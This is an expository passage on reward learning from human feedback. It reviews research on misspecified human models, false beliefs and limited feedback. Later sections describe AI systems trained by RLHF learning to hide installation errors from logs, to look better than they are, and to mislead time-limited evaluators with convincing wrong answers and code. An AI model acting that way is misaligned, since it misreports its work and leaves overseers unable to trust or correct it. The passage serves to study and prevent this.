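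The habit explanation, that people don't care and simply act this way, is even simpler. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function also determines the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The habit explanation adds very little to that minimum. An explanation that people would endorse has to contain much more, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the endorsed explanation is much more complex, but they don't prove it. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could encode that explanation in a single symbol.

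A toy environment may hide the problem that a preference for simple explanations can lead a learner to the wrong values. If the simulated human is a short program with a short reward function, the true explanation of its behaviour is close to the simplest one, so the preference doesn't steer the learner away from it. With real people it would, because the true explanation is more complex.

The learner needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which concern what counts as rational or which rewards are likely. For the tea drinker, it might be enough to assume that people usually mean what they say about drinks. People must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. Some methods in the previous section also implicitly rely on them. Ghosal and colleagues' learner estimated β from tasks with known rewards, and Horter and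 colleagues' method used a language model to judge which answers were biased.

### A small error in the model, a large error in the reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan set this ambiguity aside by assuming that the data would identify a single best reward if the learner had the correct human model. They then ask how much harm an incorrect model does. The reward depends on one or more unknown numbers, called θ, such as the penalty for stepping on the rug. The learner picks the θ that makes the observed behaviour most likely under its assumed model.

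They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(human, model) = Σ P_human(a) × log(P_human(a) / P_model(a))

The sum runs over the possible actions a. The divergence is zero if the model gives every action its correct probability, and it grows when the person often does things the model treats as unlikely. If the model gives route A a probability of 73% and the person picks it 67% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01. If the person picks it 27% of the time, the divergence is 0.46.

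Their first theorem is discouraging. Take any task with continuous actions (such as how far to turn a wheel), any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. There is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like in every situation, and for whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. (The factor of a half seems slightly too strong. If the learner's estimate falls in the middle of a range, the true value is at most half the range away, which is a quarter of the largest squared distance. The theorem's message survives the correction.)

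The proof constructs this person by changing the model only in very narrow ranges around the actions in the data. In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ sets which end of the scale is more rewarding. The person acts as the model predicts, except that when θ is almost 0, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose actions extremely close to 1. The learner sees a single action at 1 and infers that θ is near 1, when it is near 0. Narrowing the range brings the divergence as close to zero as desired.

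Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, which seems right, because the bias would have to favour exactly the recorded actions while nearly identical actions remained rare. But the theorem shows that a small divergence does not by itself guarantee that the right values are learned. Any guarantee requires a further assumption about how people behave.

### When the error stays in proportion

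Their second theorem supplies one:

average of (θ_learned − θ_true)² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(human, model)

The left side averages over possible sets of demonstrations, and the right side over the situations the person actually encounters. The theorem requires both the person's behaviour and the assumed model to be strongly log-concave in θ, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c.

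This condition rules out an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises and then becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple gridworld in which the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. The condition fails here because of the gridworld's layout, not because of anything unusual about the person.

The curve must not flatten out either. In the rug world, the Boltzmann formula's curvature is 0.25 when the penalty for stepping on the rug is 2 points but only 0.0003 when the penalty is 10, because the person then almost never steps on the rug. The factor 2/c therefore rises from 8 to about 6,000. Someone who always avoids the rug reveals little about how much they dislike it, so a small error in the model can move the estimate a long way.

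How informative the bound is depends on how much the short-sighted person from the previous section underweights next month's cleaning bill. Suppose the learner knows that the penalty is between 1 and 3 points, and the true penalty is 3. If the person gives the bill nine-tenths of its proper weight, the learner estimates 2.7. The squared error is 0.09 and the bound is 0.13, which is informative. If the person gives the bill a third of its proper weight, the learner estimates 1 and the squared error is 4. The bound is then 62, which is uninformative because the known range already limits the squared error to 4.

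The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In three small gridworlds, a simulated human could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer the goal's value. The simulated human either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In all three gridworlds, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from how simulated pilots flew. Some pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished training.

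In the human test, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a neural network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the player in steps from a near-optimal pilot to the trained network, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved.

These results support the claim that more accurate human models lead to better inferences, but the tests were easy. In each experiment, the reward had only one unknown parameter. In the human test, the intermediate models were all blends of the same two pilots, so they varied only in the amount of one error. The imitation also combined the behaviour of ten people into a single model.

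### Can anyone check the bound on a real person?

To calculate the bound, you need to know how far the person's behaviour is from what the model predicts at the true reward. An experimenter can work this out in a toy environment, but someone observing a real person can't, because the true reward is what they are trying to learn. They can only check how well the model fits at the inferred reward.

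That check can be useless. When the person gives the cleaning bill a third of its weight, the learner infers a penalty of 1 and its model fits their choices perfectly, so the divergence is zero even though the penalty is wrong by 2 points. The curvature c has a similar problem, because it depends on how the same person would behave if they wanted something different.

Researchers can get around this in tasks where they assign the goal, such as Lunar Lander, and measure the divergence directly. They then have to assume that people err in the same way when pursuing their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues found that a β estimated on one task did not carry over to another when people were optimistic, which is a reason for caution about this assumption. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could produce catastrophically bad inferences without anyone knowing.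 The theorem gives researchers a good reason to improve human models, but they can't use it to show that a particular model is accurate enough.

### Which errors a learner tolerates

Another approach is to ask which kinds of error are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. They give the learner unlimited data, and judge the learned reward by whether it has the same best policies as the true reward, or more strictly by whether it ranks all policies in the same order. (A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation.)

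| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality: the person always acts optimally | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy: the person also values acting randomly | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

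The Boltzmann model works better here than its reputation suggests. B-Pref's Mistake teacher meets the condition in the middle column, but the short-sighted person, who usually picks the worse route, does not.

The tolerance for a wrong β seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating people's reliability does a lot of harm, but the difference is probably due to the set-up. A learner with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had limited feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards.

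With any of the three models, assuming a wrong discount rate (how much less the person values later rewards) or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes can cause the wrong values to be learned. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a nearly correct discount rate need not give a nearly correct ranking, though Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would.

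Suppose a traveller can go to a town directly or through a village, and we change the rewards by adding 990 points for entering the village and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone who multiplies each later step's reward by 0.99, the penalty counts as 990 and cancels the bonus, so their behaviour stays the same. For someone who uses 0.98, the penalty counts as 980 and the village route gains 10 points, which could reverse the ranking of the two routes. A learner that assumes 0.98 while watching a traveller who uses 0.99 cannot tell whether these changes were made. Bringing the two discount rates closer together doesn't solve this, because a larger bonus and penalty can produce the same 10-point gain.

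The same thing happens with slippery ground. Suppose a step to the right lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for any of these, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they produce the same behaviour. A learner that assumes the ground isn't slippery counts only the reward for straight right, so it expects the two functions to produce moves in opposite directions.

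Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward error by squared distance. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it a long way in squared distance without changing any decision. Yet a person who prefers route A by 0.01 and a person who prefers route B by 0.01 have very close reward functions, although their preferences are opposite. At β = 1, they pick route A 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure based on how rewards rank policies. They prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee a small error in the learned reward when actual behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount. Excluding small reward functions does not help, because a reward function can be large just from giving 100 points per step whatever the person does, and still contain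 only a tiny preference between actions.

These are worst-case results, so one peculiar reward function is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate point out that some of the failures may disappear if the learner considers fewer reward functions. For example, a wrong discount rate doesn't matter in this sense if only one step in the environment can carry a reward. Such a restriction probably explains much of the contrast with Hong and colleagues' experiments. When the only unknown is the value of a goal, the learner cannot represent hidden payments in a village. The neural networks that developers use as reward models can represent a vast range of reward functions, including odd ones. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces the odd ones.

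### Options the person never considered

A human model also includes a list of the options the person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts, even though choosing the only bag they saw is no evidence of which they prefer.

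Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four gridworlds containing lava. The simulated human always demonstrated the best route they knew, and the robot sometimes had the wrong list of routes. The table shows regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list, averaged over 24 trials of each kind.

| Robot's list of the person's options | Was the best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
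|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors did no harm. The last row's average comes from a few severe failures, the worst with a regret of 24.7. They happened when the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person chose the less bad of two poor routes, but the only alternatives on the robot's list were shorter routes with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

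The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain. The average regret is therefore zero if both arrangements are equally likely. That average is reassuring only if errors are equally likely in both directions, and they may not be, because people overlook options for systematic reasons. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated human considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean "end", and the regret was 0.67.

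Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a long list of options. This makes the disasters in the last row less likely, but it would not help the supermarket robot, whose list was already too long. The study used mostly random lists and leaves open how often each kind of error occurs with real people.

### Learning the bias from data

If researchers can't write down an accurate human model, the learner might be able to discover one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural planner to imitate how a demonstrator plans, without telling it which bias to expect. This sometimes gave better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural planner only approximated an exact planner, and using the approximation worsened the inferences much more than learning the bias improved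 them. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with some knowledge of human biases.

Errors from approximate planning are an engineering problem that better planners could reduce. Better planners would not solve the problem Mindermann and Armstrong identified, because even a learner with a perfect planner and unlimited observations of behaviour could not tell whether the tea drinker likes tea. Tasks whose rewards the learner already knows can help, but only if people plan the same way in tasks whose rewards it doesn't know. A toy environment can guarantee this by using one planner throughout, so a fair test would also include simulated humans whose biases change between tasks.

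### Varying the gap in a toy environment

A matched test measures performance only when the simulated human behaves exactly as the learner's model assumes, and the theorems show that this is little guide to performance when the model is slightly wrong. A more informative test starts from a match and widens the gap between human and model in steps, measuring how quickly the learned reward gets worse. The comparison should include a learner that ignores the feedback and keeps its prior beliefs, because Chan and colleagues found that inference with a wrong model can be worse than no inference at all.

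The kind of error in the human model matters as much as its size. A wrong β may have little effect on the learned values where a slightly wrong discount rate has a large one, so varying β alone is not enough. The discount rate, the person's beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes, and the options they consider are also candidates to vary. The number of unknowns in the reward should vary too, because a method that works despite a mismatch when it has to infer the value of one goal might fail when every square can have its own value.

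Numerical distance from the true reward can exaggerate harmless differences and miss ones that reverse the recommended behaviour, so it is safer to let an agent optimise the learned reward and measure how well it does on the true one. It is also worth repeating this test in a second world with different dynamics, because Skalse and Abate show that even a correct human model can't guarantee that a reward learned in one world recommends the right behaviour in another. In the slippery example, the reward functions that recommend opposite directions on firm ground are indistinguishable on slippery ground, so a test there would give both the top score.

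## Must the simulated human hold mistaken beliefs about the AI and the world?

People judge an AI by what they think it did and what they expect to happen next, and they can be wrong about both, but most simulated humans can't be wrong about either. For example, B-Pref's simulated teachers, even the error-prone ones, compute their answers from the true reward for everything the robot did in each clip. Chan and colleagues' simulated optimists and pessimists planned with distorted probabilities, but the same distortion affected every outcome. A person's false belief is usually about one thing, such as whether a particular ledge is safe, and it can disappear when the person learns more.

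### A harmless cliff

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short path along a cliff edge, which loses 6 points, or by a long path inland, which loses 10. The short path is safe, but the person giving feedback believes it carries a 20% risk of a fall that would lose another 100 points. They calculate its expected loss as 6 + 0.2 × 100 = 26 points, so they choose the long path.

When a person gives up 4 points to stay away from a harmless edge, a learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct can only conclude that they dislike the edge itself by more than 4 points. More data makes this conclusion more precise. If the person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.1, they pick the long path 83% of the time, and a learner that knows β infers that they dislike the edge by 20 points, which is the loss they mistakenly expect from the risk of falling. The learner will then give up as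 many as 20 points to avoid any edge, including edges the person knows to be safe.

Even when the simulated human can hold mistaken beliefs, different combinations of belief and preference can produce the same feedback. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, someone who believes the risk is 10% and dislikes the edge by 10 points gives exactly the same answers as someone who believes the risk is 20% and doesn't mind the edge. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the penalty. Suppose a net below the cliff reduces it to 10. A person who believes the risk is 20% but doesn't mind the edge then values the short path at 8 and takes it, while a person who correctly thinks the edge is safe but dislikes it by 20 points still goes inland. In a toy environment where the penalty is always 100, no amount of feedback on these two paths can separate the belief from the dislike.

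### A trial with 211 people

Researchers had long assumed that false beliefs like this one distort people's feedback on sequences of actions. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 participants. The participants helped a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie through 6×12 gridworlds containing 12 to 25 holes. The goal stayed the same, and only beliefs about the ground varied.

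The researchers showed each participant a dry, grassy version of the gridworlds and an icy one, then randomly assigned them one. Participants next read a randomly chosen text saying either that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. They rated on a five-point scale how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. Then they gave three types of feedback: choosing between two routes, correcting a route by dragging points on it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to stop and replan. Elfie never carried out any of the plans, so participants could not learn whether the text was true.

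The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the text's effect on feedback passed through the participant's belief about slipping. This estimate multiplies the text's effect on the belief by the belief's effect on feedback. The table shows the results in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that being told the ground was safe lowered the perceived risk or moved feedback towards routes near the holes.

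| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe text on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Effect of perceived risk on feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the text on feedback through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| 95% interval for that effect | −0.92 to −0.29 | −0.55 to −0.15 |
| Effect of the text on feedback by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

In total, the text moved feedback by about one standard deviation in both settings. The measured belief accounts for just over half of this on grass and a third on ice, although that difference was not statistically significant. Some participants may have done what they thought the text was hinting at, even though it described the ground and gave no orders. A single five-point rating is also a crude measure of belief, so part of the belief's effect may appear in the last row. The researchers randomised the text but not the belief, so caution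 may have led some people both to rate the edge as riskier and to avoid it more, though the analysis adjusted for each participant's earlier risk rating and route.

The trial found no significant difference between the three types of feedback. Replacing comparisons with corrections would therefore probably not remove the problem.

The sample was narrow. Undergraduates made up 81% of it, 97% of participants had ties to Arizona State University, and the average age was 20. Older people's feedback probably depends on their beliefs too, but the size of the effect could differ. The experimenters also planted the beliefs, in strong terms, so the trial does not measure how often people form false beliefs on their own. This is a more serious limit for anyone designing a simulated human. Shaheen and colleagues also did not train a learner on the feedback, so they did not measure the damage to the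 learned reward.

People's mistaken beliefs about the AI may persist even after they see it at work. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the AI attempt the action that would prove them wrong. For example, someone who always sends the robot inland never sees it walk safely along the edge. If a simulated human learns from what it observes, its feedback should therefore affect what it observes.

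### Beliefs about what the AI can do

The 20% risk could also reflect a belief that the robot might be clumsy. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people comparing two clips consider how well the AI would do after each clip ends. The standard human model adds up the rewards within each clip. Another existing model judges each action by how good it would be if the AI behaved perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with however the person believes the AI would behave.

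Overconfidence in the AI can do as much harm as excessive caution. Suppose the robot falls from the edge 20% of the time, but the person thinks it is steady. They prefer a clip of the short path in which nothing goes wrong, and the trained robot then loses 26 points per trip on average when it could have lost 10. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of loss. If the person misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained AI loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. At γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgement. The proof assumes error-free answers about single steps and an AI that respects all of them.

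The paper also includes a simulation in a 7×7 gridworld with a goal and two cliff squares. The AI moved at random some percentage of the time, and the simulated human's assumption about that percentage could be wrong. The table shows the AI's average return after training.

| Random moves the human assumed | AI moves at random 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
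| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief about the agent's skill gave the best result in three of the table's four columns. The largest losses, of 4 to 6 points, came from underrating a perfect agent. Dandekar and colleagues emphasise instead the danger of overrating clumsy agents, which led them to walk beside the cliffs. For the clumsiest agent, assuming 10% random moves was worse than assuming none, even though 10% was closer to the truth.

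To test whether real people have such beliefs, the researchers asked participants to compare 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After quality checks, 46 people remained in each group.

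Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general without changing their opinion of this car.

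This evidence is weaker than the evidence on beliefs about the world, but it suggests when a simulated human needs a view of the AI's abilities. An experimenter can leave this view out when error-free answers are unlimited and the AI is capable of perfect behaviour, because the human would then be right to assume a perfect AI. The view matters when the AI will remain imperfect and the clips end before the consequences appear.

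### Feedback from a partial view

People can also be wrong about what the AI has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such feedback. In their model, the person sees an observation, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief about what might have happened. They value the observation at the average reward of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems, and choose between observations by the Boltzmann formula. A learner that assumes the person saw everything learns to reward how good the AI's behaviour looks, so RLHF trains the AI to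 look good even with unlimited data.

The gap between how good behaviour looks and how good it is can have either sign. Overestimation error is the amount by which behaviour looks better than it is, and underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Both are zero when the gap runs the other way, and Lang and colleagues average each over everything the AI does. They then define two failures by comparison with the best possible policy:

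- Deceptive inflation: the AI's overestimation error is higher, and its behaviour looks better overall.
- Overjustification: the AI's underestimation error is lower, but its behaviour is actually worse.

Their examples involve an AI that installs software while the person sees only a log. To illustrate deceptive inflation, suppose an installation succeeds half the time and a success is worth 6 points. A failure is worth −4 points if the log shows the error message and −5 if the AI hides it, because the user then can't diagnose the problem. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and leaves the log empty, as a hidden failure does. When the log is empty, the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried.

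Installing normally is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 point, and the person values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 points. But the person thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, so they value an empty log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Hiding errors therefore looks worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 points, and RLHF trains the AI to do it. The overestimation error rises from 0 to 2.25. Installing normally would look better only if the person were more than 80% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

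To illustrate overjustification, suppose an installation that always succeeds is worth 5 points to the user and normally leaves no message. The AI can print a long report, but this annoys the user and reduces the value to 4. If the user thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a quiet success or no attempt, which is worth 0, they value it at 2.5, so the AI learns to print the report. Printing it reduces the user's underestimation error from 2.5 to 0 but leaves them a point worse off.

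More trust does not necessarily help. If the person were 90% sure that an empty log meant success, they would value the empty log at 4.5 and no longer reward the report. But they would reward skipping the installation just as much as doing it. In Lang and colleagues' version, where installations sometimes fail with a visible error, skipping looks strictly better than installing, and a simulated AI trained with this level of trust learned to skip.

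Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policies RLHF selects differ from the best ones, provided the same events always produce the same observation. This is because how good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus its overestimation error, minus its underestimation error. The policy that looks best is worse than the best policy but looks better, so it must have a larger overestimation error or a smaller underestimation error.

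But a partial view alone does not produce these failures. If the person in the first example knew that the AI always hid its errors, they would know that an empty log meant failure, and they would value hiding errors correctly. Lang and colleagues show that this holds in general for a person who knows the AI's policy and reasons perfectly about it. An environment would therefore not reproduce the problem if its simulated human's beliefs automatically kept up with the AI's current behaviour, even if that human saw only the log.

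### Correcting for what the person believed

If the learner knew what the person believed, it could treat feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the person imagined rather than the real behaviour. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while a learner that knew the simulated human's beliefs found it in three, though one of those successes was luck.

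Knowing the person's beliefs could not remove the ambiguity that caused the failure. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI had set errors to be hidden, so a learner can infer from the feedback only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. The learner can fit all the feedback by assigning a very high value to successes where errors were set to be hidden and a low value to successes where they were not, and this reward would still teach the AI to hide errors.

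Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionately small error in the inferred values, unlike the slightly wrong discount rates in the previous section. But the constant of proportionality can be large, and the learner still needs a nearly correct account of what the person believes about every possible course of events.

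Nobody holds beliefs that detailed, so Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a story is scary. They describe a belief as a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. The person's score for something is the sum of each feature's believed strength times how much the person likes that feature. Given the believed strengths, the learner can find the person's values by solving linear equations. In one example, a child, Alice, gives scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4 to four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The only values for those four features that fit her scores are −2, 2, 1 and −1, in that order.

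Ambiguity remains if the person never notices a feature that matters. Suppose an evaluator scores several pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. A learner that assumes they saw it will conclude from their normal score that vulnerabilities are harmless. A learner that knows they missed it avoids this mistake but has no evidence of how they value vulnerabilities, so even a reward for adding them fits the feedback. One more example, in which the evaluator spots a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first one. In general, the ambiguity disappears if combinations of what the person believed they saw can reproduce every combination of features that can occur.

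The learner may not know which features a person uses to think about the world. Lang and Forré show that it can use a substitute model that covers the true one, which means the substitute can represent every pairing of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the substitute, the learner recovers the right values without knowing the true model. Suppose the person thinks only of "vulnerabilities" in general, while the learner distinguishes database attacks from memory errors and knows which ones the person notices. The learner's model covers the person's because it can give both kinds the same value.

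However, a covering model can leave more ambiguity. If the evaluator has only ever noticed database attacks, the learner can determine their view of vulnerabilities as a whole, but not what they think of memory errors. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the concepts people use. That proposal is preliminary. Their results are purely theoretical and assume that features combine linearly and that people can report exact scores.

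### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this kind of failure in language models judged by real people. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked.

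For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and another on a general reward learned from users' comparisons of chatbots. The table compares evaluators' verdicts before and after RLHF. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate before | After |
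|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after RLHF. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, since they still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained models were better at inventing or selecting evidence for wrong answers, and contradicted themselves less often in their arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. One wrong program passed all of these tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators (p = 0.049).

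These evaluators had the whole passage or program in front of them but lacked time, so this was not literally partial observation. Lang and Forré's framework still applies, because it allows for a person who sees everything but misjudges its features. When a verdict is either right or wrong, an overestimation error is a false positive, so the rise in false positives is consistent with deceptive inflation.

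A fully informed simulated human could not have produced this failure, because it would approve only correct answers and approval could not rise without correctness. Wen and colleagues came close to running this experiment when they trained models directly on correctness. The models became more correct, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the other rewards. An experimenter who used a fully informed simulated human for both training and evaluation would have concluded that RLHF worked.

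In a study by Wen and colleagues, however, a simple simulated human with limited information was enough to train a model that misled real people. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to learn a reward from, so they first watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between people's verdicts and true correctness. The trained model misled people even though they wrote different tests. The rule included no explicit beliefs about the AI or the world, but it reproduced the relevant limit on what people check.

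A toy environment in which the experimenter scripts the AI's deception may be a poor test of remedies, even if the simulated human is realistic. Earlier researchers had built a detector that almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and the detector did little better than chance.

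## How limited must the human's feedback be?

Real people answer slowly, get tired and usually expect to be paid. A simulated human can answer a million questions overnight, so unless the experimenter sets a limit, a toy environment gives the learner far more feedback than people would. With unlimited answers, methods that differ only in how quickly they learn all look equally good.

### Counting feedback in bits

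Feedback bandwidth is the information in each answer multiplied by the number of answers. It is measured in bits, and one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose the penalty for stepping on the rug is a whole number from 1 to 64, all equally likely, and the robot can offer a detour of any cost. If it asks whether the person would rather step on the rug or lose 32.5 points on a detour, either answer rules out 32 penalties. Six questions that each halve the remaining penalties leave only one, because 2⁶ = 64. Identifying the penalty takes 6 bits, and each comparison provides at most one.

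People also make mistakes. If each answer is right with probability p, it carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance that an answer is right | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed for 6 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 12 |
| 75% | 0.19 | about 32 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 207 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

These counts are minimums. They assume that the true penalty is on the list, that mistakes are independent, and that the learner knows the error rate. Even then, 12 answers at 90% accuracy would leave some chance of error, because the formula gives the best possible rate over a long series of answers. The counts also assume that every question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. A question that only checks whether the penalty is exactly 23 yields 0.12 bits on average, even from someone who never errs.

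The table also treats all questions as equally hard. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, people rarely get the first question wrong, since most penalties are far from 32.5. But to tell a penalty of 31 from one of 32, the robot has to offer a detour costing 31.5, and the person answers correctly only 62% of the time. That last bit of information alone takes about 23 answers. B-Pref's Mistake teacher doesn't model this difference in difficulty, because its error rate is the same for every question.

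The bit count also doesn't separate useful bits from misleading ones. Someone who gets 90% of comparisons wrong also conveys 0.53 bits per answer, but those bits help only a learner that accounts for the person's tendency to answer wrongly.

### Answers that say more than "left" or "right"

Researchers can measure the information in other kinds of feedback the same way by treating each as a choice from a set of options, a view called reward-rational choice. Someone who rates a route from 1 to 10 chooses among ten options, so a rating carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Someone who demonstrates a six-step route, with four possible moves at each step, chooses among 4,096 sequences, so a demonstration carries at most 12 bits.

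An answer can reveal much less than this about the reward. In the original rug world only two routes make sense, so a perfect demonstration shows only whether the penalty is above or below 2 points, which is at most one bit however many steps the person takes. By contrast, the sentence "the rug penalty is 23 points" conveys all 6 bits to a learner that already knows what a rug is. The format also affects how much information the learner receives, because people are more reliable in some formats than in others.

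In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments: six with walking or swimming robots, three with cars and one with a robot arm. The simulated human gave ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a cluster of similar situations and actions), and comparisons between two such clusters. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback, using 10,000 items.

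No single kind of feedback was best in every environment. The two descriptive kinds usually produced the best robots, but demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. Descriptions held up better than ratings and comparisons when the researchers added noise. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single kind in one environment but did no better than the average kind in another, so adding more kinds of feedback will not necessarily help a learner.

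The experiment is good evidence against treating comparisons as the default, but it provides little evidence about bandwidth, because 10,000 ratings and 10,000 comparisons contain different amounts of information and would take people different amounts of effort. Each description was the exact average of the true reward over a cluster, which no person could report, and the demonstrations came from trained expert agents. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people and suggest fitting the simulated noise to human data.

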